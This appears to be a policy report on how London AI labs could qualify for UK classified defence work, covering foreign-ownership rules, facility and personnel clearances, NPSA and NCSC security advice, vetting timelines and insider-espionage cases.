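| Nature and extent of the FOCI | Extensive, since the British companies depend on their groups for money and probably for computer systems |
| Level of foreign ownership or control | Total at DeepMind; OpenAI UK Ltd has a single shareholder |

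The policy does not weight these factors or set a pass mark, so a lab with a wholly American owner could pass, and having a fully British board does not guarantee that a lab will.

Anthropic's ownership would take the longest to assess. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its planned share sale, describes control of the American parent as divided between two bodies. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, can elect a majority of the directors. A company owned by the seven founders would have 50.1% of the votes on most other matters after the sale.

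After the sale, Amazon would own 14.7% of Anthropic and Google 13.7%, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). Amazon could raise its share to 23.8% by converting the rest of its loans into stock. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) says these shares generally carry no votes. They would normally gain votes if Amazon or Google sold them to an unconnected buyer, but the buyer still could not outvote the founders.

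ISAC would probably start with the founders and trustees, but it would also have to consider the two big investors, because the definition of FOCI includes indirect power and Anthropic relies on both companies for computing. A supplier that could cut off a lab's access to chips might have more influence over it than a shareholder with a few votes.

### Changes that a lab must report

A cleared company must report any foreign purchase that takes one holder to 5% or more of its stock, in advance where possible and otherwise immediately. The threshold applies to stock rather than votes, so non-voting shares appear to count.

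The rule is less clear about shares in a parent company. DeepMind Holdings owns all of DeepMind Technologies, so a foreign fund that bought 5% of Alphabet would not change the British company's own list of shareholders. But the policy also requires reports of proposed changes in ownership and control, and of anything else that may affect the company's security status. A lab should agree with ISAC in advance which purchases higher up the group it has to report. If the parent's shares trade on a stock exchange, the lab may hear about a purchase only afterwards. (The government has separate powers over such deals under the National Security and Investment Act 2021.)

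The lab would also have to report every change of director, and every appointment of a foreign or dual national to a post with influence over who works on classified projects. London's AI labs recruit managers worldwide, so these reports could be far more common than reports about shares.

If the cleared company gets a new owner, its government contracts do not automatically carry over. The department and ISAC must first be satisfied that the new owner will protect the material and that the company still meets the criteria for clearance.

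### Repairing the board

The easiest remedy is to appoint new directors. Alphabet could replace one of DeepMind's two directors with a British resident, who would also have to chair the board. To keep both current directors, it would need to add two British residents to reach half, or three for a majority. OpenAI could replace its corporate director with a British person.

At least one of the new directors would have to take an active role, because the Board Level Contact must be senior enough to make the company fix its failings. A nominee from a firm that supplies directors to foreign companies might satisfy the nationality rule but would struggle to make a senior Gemini engineer change anything. A research leader or senior lawyer in the London office would be a better choice.

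A UK management board would let the parent keep its present directors. This might suit a group that puts the same few lawyers and finance managers on the boards of many subsidiaries. But contractual responsibility for security stays with the board of directors, who could presumably overrule the management board or abolish it. A sponsor would want the management board's powers in writing, including the final say on who enters the secure room.

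The third remedy is a separate subsidiary for classified work, with its own British board, staff and premises. It would suit DeepMind best, because Alphabet would have to move some staff into the cleared company anyway. The British arms of Anthropic and OpenAI already employ people directly, with 43 and 55 staff respectively in 2024, according to City AM.

A new subsidiary would have no record of its own for ISAC to check, and would have to pay for its own security staff. Under the Ministry of Defence's subcontracting rules, it also could not pass SECRET files to DeepMind colleagues in the same building unless their site had a full FSC. The subsidiary would therefore need to hire or borrow the researchers and have them work in its own rooms.

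### American-owned companies that already do secret work

American ownership is common in British defence. The British arm of General Dynamics builds the Army's Ajax armoured vehicles. Until 2021 a consortium led by Lockheed Martin ran the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes Britain's nuclear warheads. Palantir, also American, has a software contract with the Ministry of Defence.

These cases show that the ministry will trust American-owned companies with very sensitive work. They reveal little about how those companies satisfied ISAC, because clearances are confidential. The weapons establishment is also unusual because the ministry owned the sites and could take back their management, as it did in 2021. It could not do this with an AI lab's models.

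Google Cloud's contract for SECRET-level computing is the nearest precedent for DeepMind, because both belong to Alphabet. It suggests the ministry does not consider Alphabet's ownership disqualifying. But the announcements do not describe the board of the Google company that does the work, and that company may not need an FSC for it. Google Cloud's promise to hire a UK team concerns who can access the system, not who directs the company.

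If its sister company Google Cloud has set up a British team that Californian managers cannot overrule on security, DeepMind could learn from it how to do the same. DeepMind would still need its own clearance.

### What a British board could control

If DeepMind appointed a board that met the test and won the contract to fine-tune a model on SECRET radar recordings, the board would control most of what mattered for protecting the ministry's own secrets. The directors could approve the security instructions, back the controller if he or she refused a visitor, and stop work after a breach. The computers used for the work would have no outside connection, so an administrator in California could not log in to them.

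The board would have very little power over the ordinary copies of Gemini. If the directors decided that too many people could read the weights, they could restrict access for London staff but could not remove an engineer in Mountain View from the access list. The ministry's policy notes that a supplier can also use the government's baseline controls to protect its own technology. That is useful advice for a company that runs its own systems, but DeepMind Technologies would have to persuade its parent to apply the controls.

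The accounts show how dependent the company is on Alphabet. All of its £1.3bn revenue in 2024 came from research for other Alphabet companies. Google LLC has promised to support it financially for at least a year from the accounts' approval, and the company takes part in the group's cash-pooling scheme. Managers report on research partnerships and compliance to Alphabet's board, and the British directors hear about those reports afterwards. They could object to an instruction from California, but they would find it hard to keep refusing.

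OpenAI's British company also relied on its group for money in 2024. According to City AM, it owed other group companies £39.8m at the end of the year, out of current liabilities of £42.2m.

The parent can also dismiss directors who resist. Under the Companies Act 2006, shareholders can remove a director by a simple majority vote, so a sole shareholder can always do it. ISAC would then repeat its checks and could withdraw the clearance. That risk gives the British directors some leverage, depending on how much the parent values the contract.

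A British board also could not overrule US government restrictions on a model. Fortune reported in June 2026 that Anthropic was taking two new models offline because the US Commerce Department had barred foreign nationals from using them.

A sponsor that wanted the board to have more power could ask both the parent and the subsidiary to sign an agreement. The parent could promise not to give orders about the classified work, to warn ISAC before removing a British director, and to meet the contract's conditions for protecting the base model. American rules for foreign-owned contractors already include formal agreements of this kind.

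ISAC could check the promises about the secure room fairly easily by visiting it and interviewing the directors. To check the promises about the base model, the sponsor would depend on the parent's records. If the parent stopped sending them, the sponsor's main remedy would be to end the contract, which would not change where the weights are held.

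## Securing the offices and systems with NPSA and NCSC advice

All three labs can already follow advice from the National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) without a contract, a sponsor or a British board. The advice can cover ordinary office space and commercial model weights, which a Facility Security Clearance (FSC) mostly leaves out. But following the advice is optional, and neither body appears to have published a security standard for frontier labs.

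### Why NPSA cannot oversee a lab

NPSA describes its work as research, guidance, training and advice, and mentions no power to license, inspect or fine companies. *Review of 2023*, an article in the trade magazine Professional Security, calls this advice something that "businesses can shrug off if their budgets are too tight this year".

"NPSA oversight" of a lab would therefore need a contract, a regulator or a new law to make the advice binding. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) does part of this through its physical security standard, which requires a risk assessment or site security plan and recommends a method from NPSA's predecessor for deciding what the site needs. A department could put similar terms into a lab's contract, even for work classified as OFFICIAL.

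Regulators can also lend their authority to advice. Ofcom's *Letter to operators of an essential service* tells companies that the communications regulator expects them to take measures in line with NCSC's main framework and to follow its advice on frontier AI. NCSC wrote the advice, but Ofcom supervises the companies' legal security duties. No regulator appears to have a similar role over how AI labs guard their models. (Parliament could create one, perhaps through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill.)

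Even for critical national infrastructure, a lead government department for each sector, rather than NPSA, decides which assets are critical and makes sure they are protected, according to NPSA's *Contact Us*. Data centres are one of these sectors but AI development is not, so Amazon's London data centres, which hold copies of Claude, have a lead department and Anthropic's office does not. A lab's systems might meet the official definition of critical infrastructure, which includes anything whose loss would significantly affect national security, but it is unclear which department would decide.

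Making NPSA the regulator would be awkward because so much of its work is private. It shares some of its standards only with people who have a specific need for them, and it does not answer freedom of information requests. A lab might struggle to challenge a penalty based on a standard that its lawyers could not publish. Because of this secrecy, NPSA may already have advised one of the London labs without outsiders knowing.

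### What NPSA would advise an office to do

A company following NPSA's method first lists what it needs to protect, then puts several layers of security around each item. NPSA's *Protecting Your Assets* sets out five aims for these layers: to deter an attack, detect it, delay it, limit the damage and respond. These aims apply from the street outside to the asset itself. NPSA's *Physical security* adds that losing any one layer should not greatly weaken the protection.

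Suppose a thief wants to steal a drive from a lab's server room. Guards in the lobby might deter the thief, an alarm on the server room door would detect a break-in, and a strong door would delay entry. If the door holds for five minutes after the alarm sounds and the guards take eight to arrive, the thief has three minutes inside. The lab could fit a stronger door or move the guards closer. It could also encrypt the drive so that the thief couldn't read the data.

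A lab can choose the door from NPSA's catalogue of equipment, which NPSA has tested against its own standards. NPSA also advises on hacking risks in electronic locks, cameras and alarms. A hacker could use a badge system connected to the office network to unlock doors from abroad or reach the rest of the network. NPSA and NCSC therefore run a joint scheme for assessing such products, and they tell companies to watch remote access by maintenance engineers particularly closely.

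Locked doors do little to stop an employee with a valid badge. To reduce this risk, NPSA recommends reviewing access rights regularly, separating sensitive teams from other staff and keeping desks clear. It also runs staff campaigns, including Think Before You Link, which warns about hostile agents who approach people online. This campaign would suit AI researchers, who receive many genuine messages from recruiters and could easily mistake a spy for a recruiter.

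The Frontier Model Forum, the labs' own trade body, has more detailed advice on computer access. Its *Issue Brief* recommends that companies require at least two administrators to approve security-critical tasks, log what staff do and look for unusual behaviour. It also warns against giving a person or device access just because they are on the right network. A lab could combine this with NPSA's advice by putting the people who work on unreleased models in a separate area and requiring a second person's approval before anyone there copies the weights.

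Secure Innovation is a joint NPSA and NCSC campaign for technology companies, especially young ones. Its advice covers premises, products, investors, partners and expansion abroad. Much of it would be elementary for Google, which has large security teams. The companion advice on shared buildings may be more useful to a lab that has outgrown its security procedures. NPSA's *Shared workspace users guidance* divides space into open, private and confidential areas and suggests questions for the landlord or workspace provider.

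The advice also applies to buildings the lab does not run. NPSA's *Recommended Starting Points* says data centre operators and their customers should each have a plan for managing risk. Anthropic, for example, should know how Amazon protects the London copies of Claude.

### NCSC's framework for computer systems

NCSC's *Cyber Assessment Framework 4.0* is a method for judging how well an organisation protects the computer systems behind an essential service. It has four objectives: managing risk, protecting against attacks, detecting them and limiting their effects. These break down into 14 principles and then 41 outcomes, which an assessor marks as achieved, not achieved or, in some cases, partially achieved. An outcome normally counts as achieved only if all the signs of success are present, and one sign of failure is normally enough for the assessor to mark it as not achieved.

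Several of the signs of failure would be easy to find in a multinational lab. One is that staff keep referring fairly simple decisions about risk to their superiors, as would happen if a London security manager needed permission from California to block a contractor's laptop. Another is that senior people or particular groups consider themselves exempt from the rules. A third is that the organisation assesses systems in isolation, for example by reviewing the King's Cross network without considering the American data centres it connects to.

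The lab would have to decide what its essential service was. If it chose to define this as keeping a chatbot available, the assessment would focus on failures that might interrupt the chatbot. Thieves can copy the model's weights without causing an interruption, so the lab should list keeping the weights secret as a separate aim.

A lab would also need a target. Regulators and other oversight bodies choose which outcomes matter most for their sector, and NCSC says setting such targets is not its job. Without a regulator, a lab could use the target the government sets for its own systems. The UK government's *GovAssure format example Independent Assurance Review Report* (2026) shows how this works, with a 55-page sample review of an invented "Ministry of Ministries". An outside reviewer checks the organisation's own assessment against a baseline set of outcomes and lists risks and recommendations.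 The sample is marked OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE, so the results for a real system would probably not be public.

Achieving all 41 outcomes would not prove that a lab could keep out a leading state. NCSC describes that result as "some way beyond" basic cyber hygiene, a much weaker claim than RAND makes for SL4. The framework is better for finding basic oversights, such as an administrator's account that nobody closed, than for certifying protection against the most capable spies.

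### What the two bodies have published on frontier AI

The closest either body has come to guidance on protecting frontier models is a research programme. In January 2026 the technology department (DSIT), the AI Security Institute (AISI) and NCSC announced joint work on protecting weights and other sensitive assets, and asked companies and academics for ideas by the end of February. DSIT's *Secure AI infrastructure* (2026) lists eight possible research areas. They include:

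- gateways that control what passes between more and less trusted networks without slowing AI work too much
- ways to make weights harder to copy and to prove that a machine is running the approved version
- confidential computing, in which the hardware protects data while a chip is using it
- monitoring of the fast links between AI chips, where a thief might move large files unnoticed

These areas correspond to gaps in ordinary office security. For instance, a stored model is easy to encrypt, but a computer normally has to decrypt the weights to use them, and an administrator of that computer may then be able to copy them. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *Response to Call for Information* (2026) argues that AI security must go beyond defending the edge of a network. The consortium has an interest in that conclusion because it promotes one of the technologies under consideration,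 but the weakness it describes is real.

DSIT asked which measures were ready to use, what they would cost and which ones companies could add to existing systems. It set no requirements and offered no contracts. It said it might publish a summary of the replies, but none seems to have appeared.

NCSC has published more about AI as a danger to other organisations. Its December 2026 post *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* addresses organisations of every kind. In October NCSC added a chapter on AI to its list of research problems. It is also working with AISI on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, according to the Cabinet Office. All this could help a lab defend itself, but none of it is a standard for protecting model weights.

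In 2024, DSIT proposed a voluntary code of practice on the cyber security of AI as the basis for a global standard. DSIT meant it as a baseline for AI systems in general, so a lab could meet it and still be an easy target for a foreign intelligence service. NPSA appears to have published nothing specific to frontier labs or model weights in 2025 or 2026.

### A London office, feature by feature

Suppose a lab rents four floors of a glass-fronted block at King's Cross. Most of its 400 staff sit at open desks, and the landlord runs the lobby, lifts and cameras. The lab wins two defence contracts, one at OFFICIAL and one at SECRET. The Ministry of Defence has firm rules on visitors and home working at cleared sites, but lets the supplier decide how to secure the building as long as it meets the government's baseline controls.

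The OFFICIAL team could probably stay on an open floor. It should sit together, away from the main walkway, lock up its papers at night and turn its screens so that passers-by cannot read them. The lab could put film on the windows to stop people in the building opposite looking in. NPSA's *Plan & Build* warns that glass fronts can also be vulnerable to break-ins, including ones that leave no obvious trace.

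The SECRET team would need an enclosed room, preferably without outside windows. Its walls should continue above the false ceiling and below the raised floor, because sound and people can pass through those spaces. Staff would leave phones and smart watches outside. The computers would be on a separate network. Unless the lab installed a model inside the room, researchers would lose the online coding assistants they normally use, which might slow their work more than the locked door would.

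The shared building matters little for OFFICIAL work if the lab controls the doors to its own floors. The lab should ask who can issue badges, who watches the cameras and how quickly the landlord cancels a lost pass. For SECRET work, the lab would need its own lock and alarm on the room, and the landlord should not have a key. Cleaners and repair staff would need an escort. The lab would probably need the landlord's consent to alter walls or air ducts, and should get it before promising the department a start date. It should also find out who occupies the floors above and below, and check again when those tenants change.

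AI labs often host job candidates, academics, customers and evening talks. For OFFICIAL work, receptionists can check names and issue badges, and staff can escort visitors where necessary. To enter the SECRET room or see its contents, a visitor must have a suitable clearance, a need to know and prior approval from the relevant authority. The Ministry of Defence also requires the lab to keep other visitors in the areas used for unclassified work.

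Under these rules, even the lab's own vice-president visiting from California would count as an overseas visitor, and would normally need the department's approval and an application through the US embassy in London before seeing classified material. Fire officers and health and safety inspectors have a legal right to enter. The lab can escort them and lock away or cover the secret material, but cannot refuse to let them do their jobs. At a classified meeting, someone must check the guest list, make sure phones are off and guard or lock the room during breaks.

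Home working is the clearest difference between the two jobs. The lab's Facility Security Controller can let staff work on OFFICIAL and OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE material at home if they follow the ministry's conditions. The ministry rarely allows home working on SECRET material, and only with prior written consent from the site's adviser at the Industry Security Assurance Centre (ISAC). Without that consent, a researcher who comes in three days a week could spend at most three days a week on the SECRET job, so 60 days of work would take 20 weeks instead of the 12 it would take at five days a week. The researcher could still use the lab's unreleased commercial models at home on the other two days.

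### Where to do the SECRET work

The lab could seek clearance for the whole building, seek it for one enclosed area, or send its researchers to a government site. The ministry publishes no costs for these choices, and neither ISAC nor NPSA appears to publish figures on how often each one fails. The table lists the failures that each arrangement seems most likely to encourage.

| Choice | Main cost | Likely failure | What an inspector could notice |
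|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the whole building | Vetting or escorting everyone who enters, and taking over areas that the landlord runs | Managers make exceptions for new starters, contractors and important guests | More active badges than cleared people, with too few escorts to explain the difference |
| Clear one enclosed area | Building work, separate computers and time lost going in and out | Work spreads to ordinary desks | Empty phone lockers while people are in the room, or project details in the office chat |
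| Use a government site | Travel, waiting for passes and working with fewer or older tools | Researchers visit less often and write up the work from memory at the lab | Progress reports that cover weeks when nobody signed in at the site |

Clearing the whole building is hard to justify for a small contract. The lab would still need a separate room, because cleared employees may see SECRET material only if their work requires it. At the density planned for OpenAI's new office, about 163 square feet per person, a 12-person team would need about 2,000 square feet, just over 2% of the space. Even if computers doubled the area needed, the lab would have far less to rebuild and far fewer people to vet.

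An enclosed area is better if the SECRET work will last for years or needs the lab's own specialised machines. A government site is better for a short job or a lab that is about to move, and it avoids negotiations with the landlord. The department should first check that the site has enough AI chips, since researchers who wait weeks for equipment will be tempted to test their ideas at the lab with material that too closely resembles the SECRET material.

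None of these choices would do much to protect the lab's commercial models, but a department that wanted to protect them could write the voluntary advice into the contract. It could require a security plan for the whole office based on NPSA's method, and a yearly independent review against named outcomes in NCSC's framework. The contract should state that the review covers the systems holding the model weights, including those in America. Otherwise the lab could pass by showing the reviewer a well-run office network in London.

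## Vetting the staff and finding a sponsor for their clearances

A lab can install its own locks, but only the government can grant its staff security clearances, and a sponsor has to apply for each one. Staff who work only on their employer's own models have no published route to a clearance, even if they could steal the model weights.

### What each level allows

The guidance *National security vetting*, last updated in September 2024, sets out what each level is for. In the last column, the figure in brackets applies to contractors without a Facility Security Clearance (FSC).

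| Level | What it allows | Main checks | Usual UK residence | Review after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline Personnel Security Standard (BPSS) | OFFICIAL material, and exceptionally SECRET under supervision | Identity, right to work, employment history, unspent convictions | No set period | Not a formal clearance |
| Counter-Terrorist Check (CTC) | Work near people or sites at risk of terrorist attack, or with material useful to terrorists | BPSS, plus a questionnaire, spent convictions, employer's records and MI5 records | 3 years | 10 years (5) |
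| Security Check (SC) | Regular, unsupervised access to SECRET; occasional supervised access to TOP SECRET | As for CTC, plus credit history | 5 years | 10 years (7) |
| Developed Vetting (DV) | Regular, unsupervised access to TOP SECRET | As for SC, plus a full review of finances, a long interview and interviews with referees | 10 years | 7 years (7, if the company manages its vetted staff well) |

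The residence periods are customary rather than fixed. The Cabinet Office's *HMG Personnel Security Controls* (2018) gives a range of three to ten years, depending on the clearance level, and treats a shorter stay as missing evidence rather than an automatic bar. Many of London's AI researchers come from abroad, so officials may be unable to check enough of their history. Some posts are also open only to British nationals.

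An SC is mostly a search of records. Someone with no debts, convictions or trace in MI5's files can usually get one without an interview. For a DV, an officer interviews the applicant for about three hours, usually by video, about loyalty, family, money, drugs, politics, travel and hobbies. The applicant must also provide bank statements, loan agreements and details of investments. A researcher with shares in two AI companies and relatives in four countries would have to explain all of these ties, though none need be disqualifying.

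The Enhanced Security Check falls between the two and adds an interview and a full review of finances to the SC. It is partly intended for people with powerful access to particular computer systems, and a lab's administrators fit that description well.

UK Security Vetting (UKSV), the government's main vetting service, collects the information, and either UKSV or the department that needs the clearance decides. According to UKSV's guidance for applicants, *United Kingdom Security Vetting*, a person who fails may not learn why. Employees and contractors can appeal within the organisation that refused them, and then to an independent panel. A refusal would be awkward for a lab if the person already worked on its best model, because the lab would know that officials had doubts but perhaps not what they were.

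Aftercare is the government's term for monitoring people after they have been cleared. Clearance holders report relevant changes in their lives, managers report worrying behaviour, and the company's security staff record both. The system depends heavily on aftercare because the original checks describe a person at one moment, and the next formal review may be ten years away. But the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting* found in January 2023 that UKSV had missed its target for DV aftercare checks since 2018.

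### Who can sponsor a lab's employee

The contracting authority would normally sponsor clearances for a lab's first classified contract. Sandher-Jones (2026) explained in *Defence*, a minister's written answer, that the project team at the Ministry of Defence starts the vetting if people need sensitive material to prepare a bid or do the work. A company with an FSC or Industry Personnel Security Assurance (IPSA) can sponsor people itself. The Industry Security Assurance Centre (ISAC) sponsors only security controllers and their deputies, so a lab could not ask it to sponsor researchers.

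A main contractor can also sponsor staff at subcontractors that cannot sponsor their own. If Palantir brought a lab into a defence project, it might be able to sponsor the lab's engineers, but it would then also have to oversee their aftercare. This could give Palantir, a commercial rival, a good deal of information about the lab's staff.

The sponsor owns the clearance, so a researcher who moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic could keep using it only if Anthropic had its own reason for the clearance and a sponsor willing to take it over.

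### Getting IPSA, step by step

A lab that needed an FSC would also have to get IPSA, which covers how it manages vetted staff. A lab without a cleared site could apply for IPSA alone, for example if its engineers did all their SECRET work in government buildings. The Industry Security Assurance Centre (ISAC) describes the requirements in *Industry Personnel Security Assurance*, which dates from the scheme's launch in 2021. ISAC planned to review some of them, so a lab should ask for the current version.

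1. The lab checks that it is eligible. It must be on the Companies House register and need vetted staff for contracts with the Ministry of Defence, the ministry's suppliers or an international defence body such as NATO. Without an FSC, it must also have at least 20 vetted people, or show that it will within three years.
2. ISAC checks the company with other government agencies. These checks overlap with the ones for an FSC.
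3. The lab writes its procedures. It needs oversight from the board, a working link between human resources and security, and a register of the risks that insiders pose, which ISAC recommends reviewing twice a year. It also keeps a record of every vetted person on a computer system approved for OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE information.
4. ISAC assesses whether staff follow the procedures in practice, including how they handle incidents and discipline.
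5. Once accredited, the lab can sponsor people. For each one, it completes the BPSS checks and confirms a need for material at SECRET or above before it opens an application.
6. ISAC reviews the arrangements each year and reassesses them fully every three years.

The minimum of 20 could exclude a small project. A lab that sent a 12-person team to a government site and had no plans for more classified work would not qualify, so the department would have to sponsor the team.

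DeepMind may find IPSA easier than the FSC in one respect, because IPSA's standards apply to everyone a company sponsors, whether or not it employs them directly. The company that signed the contract could therefore sponsor staff employed by another Alphabet company, if it had enough authority over them to manage their aftercare.

### Staff who handle only the lab's own weights

The fifth step excludes most of the people who matter for protecting commercial models. For example, an engineer who copies Claude's weights between data centres doesn't need access to SECRET material, so an IPSA company has no grounds to sponsor that engineer's clearance.

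The official criteria for the clearances themselves are a little wider. Someone without access to SECRET assets can also get an SC if they could "bring about the same degree of damage". A CTC can cover access to material "assessed to be of value to terrorists". An engineer able to leak a model that gave real help with making nerve agents might meet both criteria. But the department responsible for the post has to require the clearance, and no department is responsible for posts in a lab's commercial business.

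Other private industries have solved this problem. Airport staff go through government checks although most work for private companies, and the checks protect aircraft and passengers rather than official secrets. In the civil nuclear industry, the regulator decides on DV clearances. In both cases, a public body has decided that certain private jobs require vetting. Nobody has done this for AI labs, and judging by *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026), the plans that ministers announced in October 2026 did not include it.

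The US government has gone slightly further. In a June 2026 memorandum, the president told defence and intelligence agencies to help willing AI companies secure their most advanced models, and mentioned help with vetting staff. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) argues that this could let the government advise a lab on whom to trust with what, without sharing the sensitive intelligence behind the advice. A British version would suit the London labs because they could get advice based on MI5's records without seeing them.

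For now, the labs do their own checks. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the Financial Times it has strict personnel vetting and monitors insider risk, and that it has hired people from US intelligence to do some of this work. In its share-sale filing, Anthropic warns that people have sought jobs there under false identities. A careful employer can catch many of these applicants by checking passports and references and calling the previous manager, but it cannot find out whether an applicant with genuine papers has met a foreign intelligence officer whom MI5 was watching.

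### How long a clearance takes

The latest public figures are targets. UKSV aims to finish CTC and SC cases within 25 days and 85% of new DV cases within 95 days, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting* (2023). Departments may need more time after that. The Office for Nuclear Regulation took an average of 12 days to make its own decision after UKSV sent the results, according to its *Developed vetting DV clearance applications* (2024).

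The government does not disclose how long clearances actually take. When an MP asked in November 2025 for the average time at each level, the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis replied only that UKSV was meeting its targets (Parallel Parliament, *Vetting*, 2025). He repeated this in April 2026 and said that detailed figures could prejudice national security (Jarvis, *Defence*, 2026). An applicant with an unusual history could wait much longer than the target without UKSV missing it.

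Demand rose by around 60% after the pandemic while UKSV had about a third fewer staff than it needed, and by early 2023 it was missing all its agreed times for processing clearances. In *Vetting better*, Dreghorn (2024), UKSV's chief executive, writes that extra staff and simpler procedures brought new DV cases back on schedule by June 2023 and the rest by the following spring. But in October 2025 the MP for Barrow, where a shipyard builds nuclear submarines, told ministers that constituents had lost job offers because of slow clearances, according to Westminster Brief's *United Kingdom Security Vetting* (2025).

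### Choosing whom to vet among 200 people

Suppose 200 people in a lab's London office can access the weights of its most capable model. Suppose also that a government department has agreed to sponsor clearances for those whose access justifies them, which is more than the government now offers. The lab then has to decide whom to put forward.

It should start by taking access away. Many of the 200 probably have permission to open the files because nobody ever removed it, or because an old tool needed it. Just Security recommends matching the depth of vetting to the harm a person could do, with light checks for most staff and the strictest for the few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards. Applied to this lab, that might give:

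| Group | People | Access after the clear-out | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff who test the model or build products with it | 120 | Can question the model but not open its files | BPSS, or the lab's equivalent |
| Researchers who retrain the model or study its inner workings | 68 | Can run their own code on machines that hold the weights | SC |
| Administrators of storage, permissions and logs | 12 | Can copy every model and delete the evidence | DV |

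Job titles are a poor guide to who needs vetting, because a junior contractor who maintains the backup system could copy every weights file, while a research director may never need to open one. The lab should also vet people outside the AI teams who can reset an administrator's password.

The department might dispute the last row. DV is for people who see TOP SECRET material or could do as much damage as someone who does. If officials thought that losing this model would cause only SECRET-level harm, they would offer the administrators an SC or an Enhanced Security Check. The lab could reply that the 12 can reach all its models at once, including unreleased ones, and that nobody else is well placed to notice a theft by one of them.

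If the BPSS checks and questionnaires take two weeks, the SC group would finish after 14 + 25 = 39 days at the target speed, or about five and a half weeks. The DV group, with 12 days for the department's decision, would finish after 14 + 95 + 12 = 121 days, or just over 17 weeks. If the targets and the decision time count only working days, the SC group would wait seven weeks and the DV group about 23.

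These times are for cases that meet the target. If each DV case has an 85% chance of doing so, independently of the others, the chance that all 12 will is about 14% (0.85^12), so the lab should not plan any work that needs the whole group on day one. If any eight of them could run the systems, the chance of having enough cleared people on time rises to about 98%. Both figures are probably optimistic for an AI lab, because staff who have lived in several countries take longer to check.

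How much work this delays depends on what people do while they wait. A sensible plan would let current staff keep working, but require a second person to approve any copying of the weights, and make only new recruits wait. No lab would agree to lock out all 80 applicants until their clearances arrived, because it would lose about 586 person-weeks of work, or more than 11 years, and its systems would have no administrators for four months.

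With classified data, however, the lab cannot let people start work and check them later. A SECRET project would begin at least five and a half weeks after the lab chose its team, and possibly later if the site was not ready. The department could reduce the delay for the DV group by giving them SC clearance first, which would let them handle SECRET files and, occasionally, TOP SECRET ones under supervision. Putting forward a few spare people would also be wise, in case someone fails vetting or leaves.

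### What vetting would have caught

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to US prosecutors, he began copying confidential files in May 2022, and within weeks a Chinese start-up had offered him a job as its chief technology officer. Over about a year he took more than a thousand files about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres. In January 2026, a jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets.

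An SC in 2019 would probably have found nothing on Ding, because his known offences began three years later. At a British contractor with an FSC, his next review might not have come until 2029. Aftercare would have had a better chance of catching him, because a clearance holder ought to report a job offer from a foreign company and long trips abroad. But Ding hid what he was doing. Prosecutors said a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building to make it look as though he was at work when he was in China.

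Google had a better chance of catching Ding through its computer systems. He pasted text from confidential documents into a notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. This got past Google's monitoring at the time. Blocking uploads to personal accounts would have stopped that method whatever the file format. Comparing badge records with his login locations might have exposed the badge trick. A bandwidth limit designed to protect terabytes of weights would not have helped, because he was stealing documents.

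Hasaan Arshad's case is stronger evidence of the limits of vetting, because he had been vetted. He was a student on a placement at GCHQ, which requires DV of its staff. In August 2022 he connected a phone to a TOP SECRET workstation, copied data onto the phone, took it home and moved the data to a hard drive attached to his own computer. He said he had acted out of curiosity. He pleaded guilty, and in June 2025 a judge sentenced him to seven and a half years in prison, part of it for unrelated offences.

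Checking his bank statements and referees would not have revealed that a young student with a promising career was going to copy GCHQ data onto his phone. Simpler measures could have stopped him. The workstation should have blocked data transfers to and from phones, and a search at the door might have found the phone on his way in or out. GCHQ could also have limited how much a student could copy without someone else's approval. A lab setting up a SECRET room should test these controls with a real phone and a harmless file, because written rules against phones did not protect GCHQ.

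AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) reports that in October 2026 US agents charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. He has not yet faced trial. A court filing alleges that he also used the company's internal AI tool to find out which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers. He had been in regular contact with a Saudi royal who was trying to recruit him.

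A DV interviewer would have asked about such a contact if it already existed, and an honest answer would have led to more questions. The more practical lesson for OpenAI is that the search tool should show employees only what their jobs require. An assistant that can read all of a company's documents lets an employee find in seconds what used to take weeks of asking around. Former staff told Reuters that anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see details of many unrelated projects. OpenAI replied that it keeps its most sensitive work in separate, restricted stores and that the shared code does not include model weights.

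These cases give a gloomy view of vetting because its failures end up in court, while its successes stay secret. Those successes include people who never apply for a job that requires DV and people whom officials turn away. Parallel Parliament's *Cabinet Office* (2026) shows that when an MP asked how many DV applicants had been refused in 2025, the minister answered in general terms, so outsiders cannot tell how many potential spies the system stops.

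A lab that has to choose should start with the technical controls, because it can restrict file access, close ports and block personal cloud accounts for all 200 people within weeks, without a sponsor. Vetting the dozen or so people who could switch those controls off would then add a search of MI5's records, which the lab cannot get any other way.

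## Using a UK clearance in the United States and a US clearance in London

Before someone with UK Security Check (SC) clearance can enter a secure building in San Francisco, the British government has to confirm the clearance to the American government for that particular visit or contract. American officials then decide what the person may see. Americans with a US clearance go through much the same procedure in London. Neither system controls who can open a lab's commercial model weights.

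### What the two governments recognise

Britain and the United States made their General Security of Information Agreement on 14 April 1961 and added an Industrial Security Annex in April 1984. The UK government's *International Classified Exchanges* (2020) lists eight countries with such agreements and omits the US, but other official papers rely on the 1961 agreement by name. In a note published by the UK government, for example, US officials accept that, under the agreement, employees with UK clearances "may be given access" to classified American defence equipment and technical data.

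Under the security agreements described in the *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), the rulebook for American contractors (32 CFR Part 117), each government promises to protect the other's secrets about as well as the other would, and accepts limits on how it uses them and whom it passes them to. Neither government promises to share anything. A confirmed clearance therefore establishes that a person is trustworthy, but somebody with authority over the information still has to agree to release it.

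The American authorities check a British employee's clearance by sending a form to the UK National Security Authority, which is part of the Cabinet Office. A company cannot arrange this check itself. The authorities use a similar form to check whether a site has a Facility Security Clearance (FSC), because Britain doesn't issue FSC certificates that a company could show to customers.

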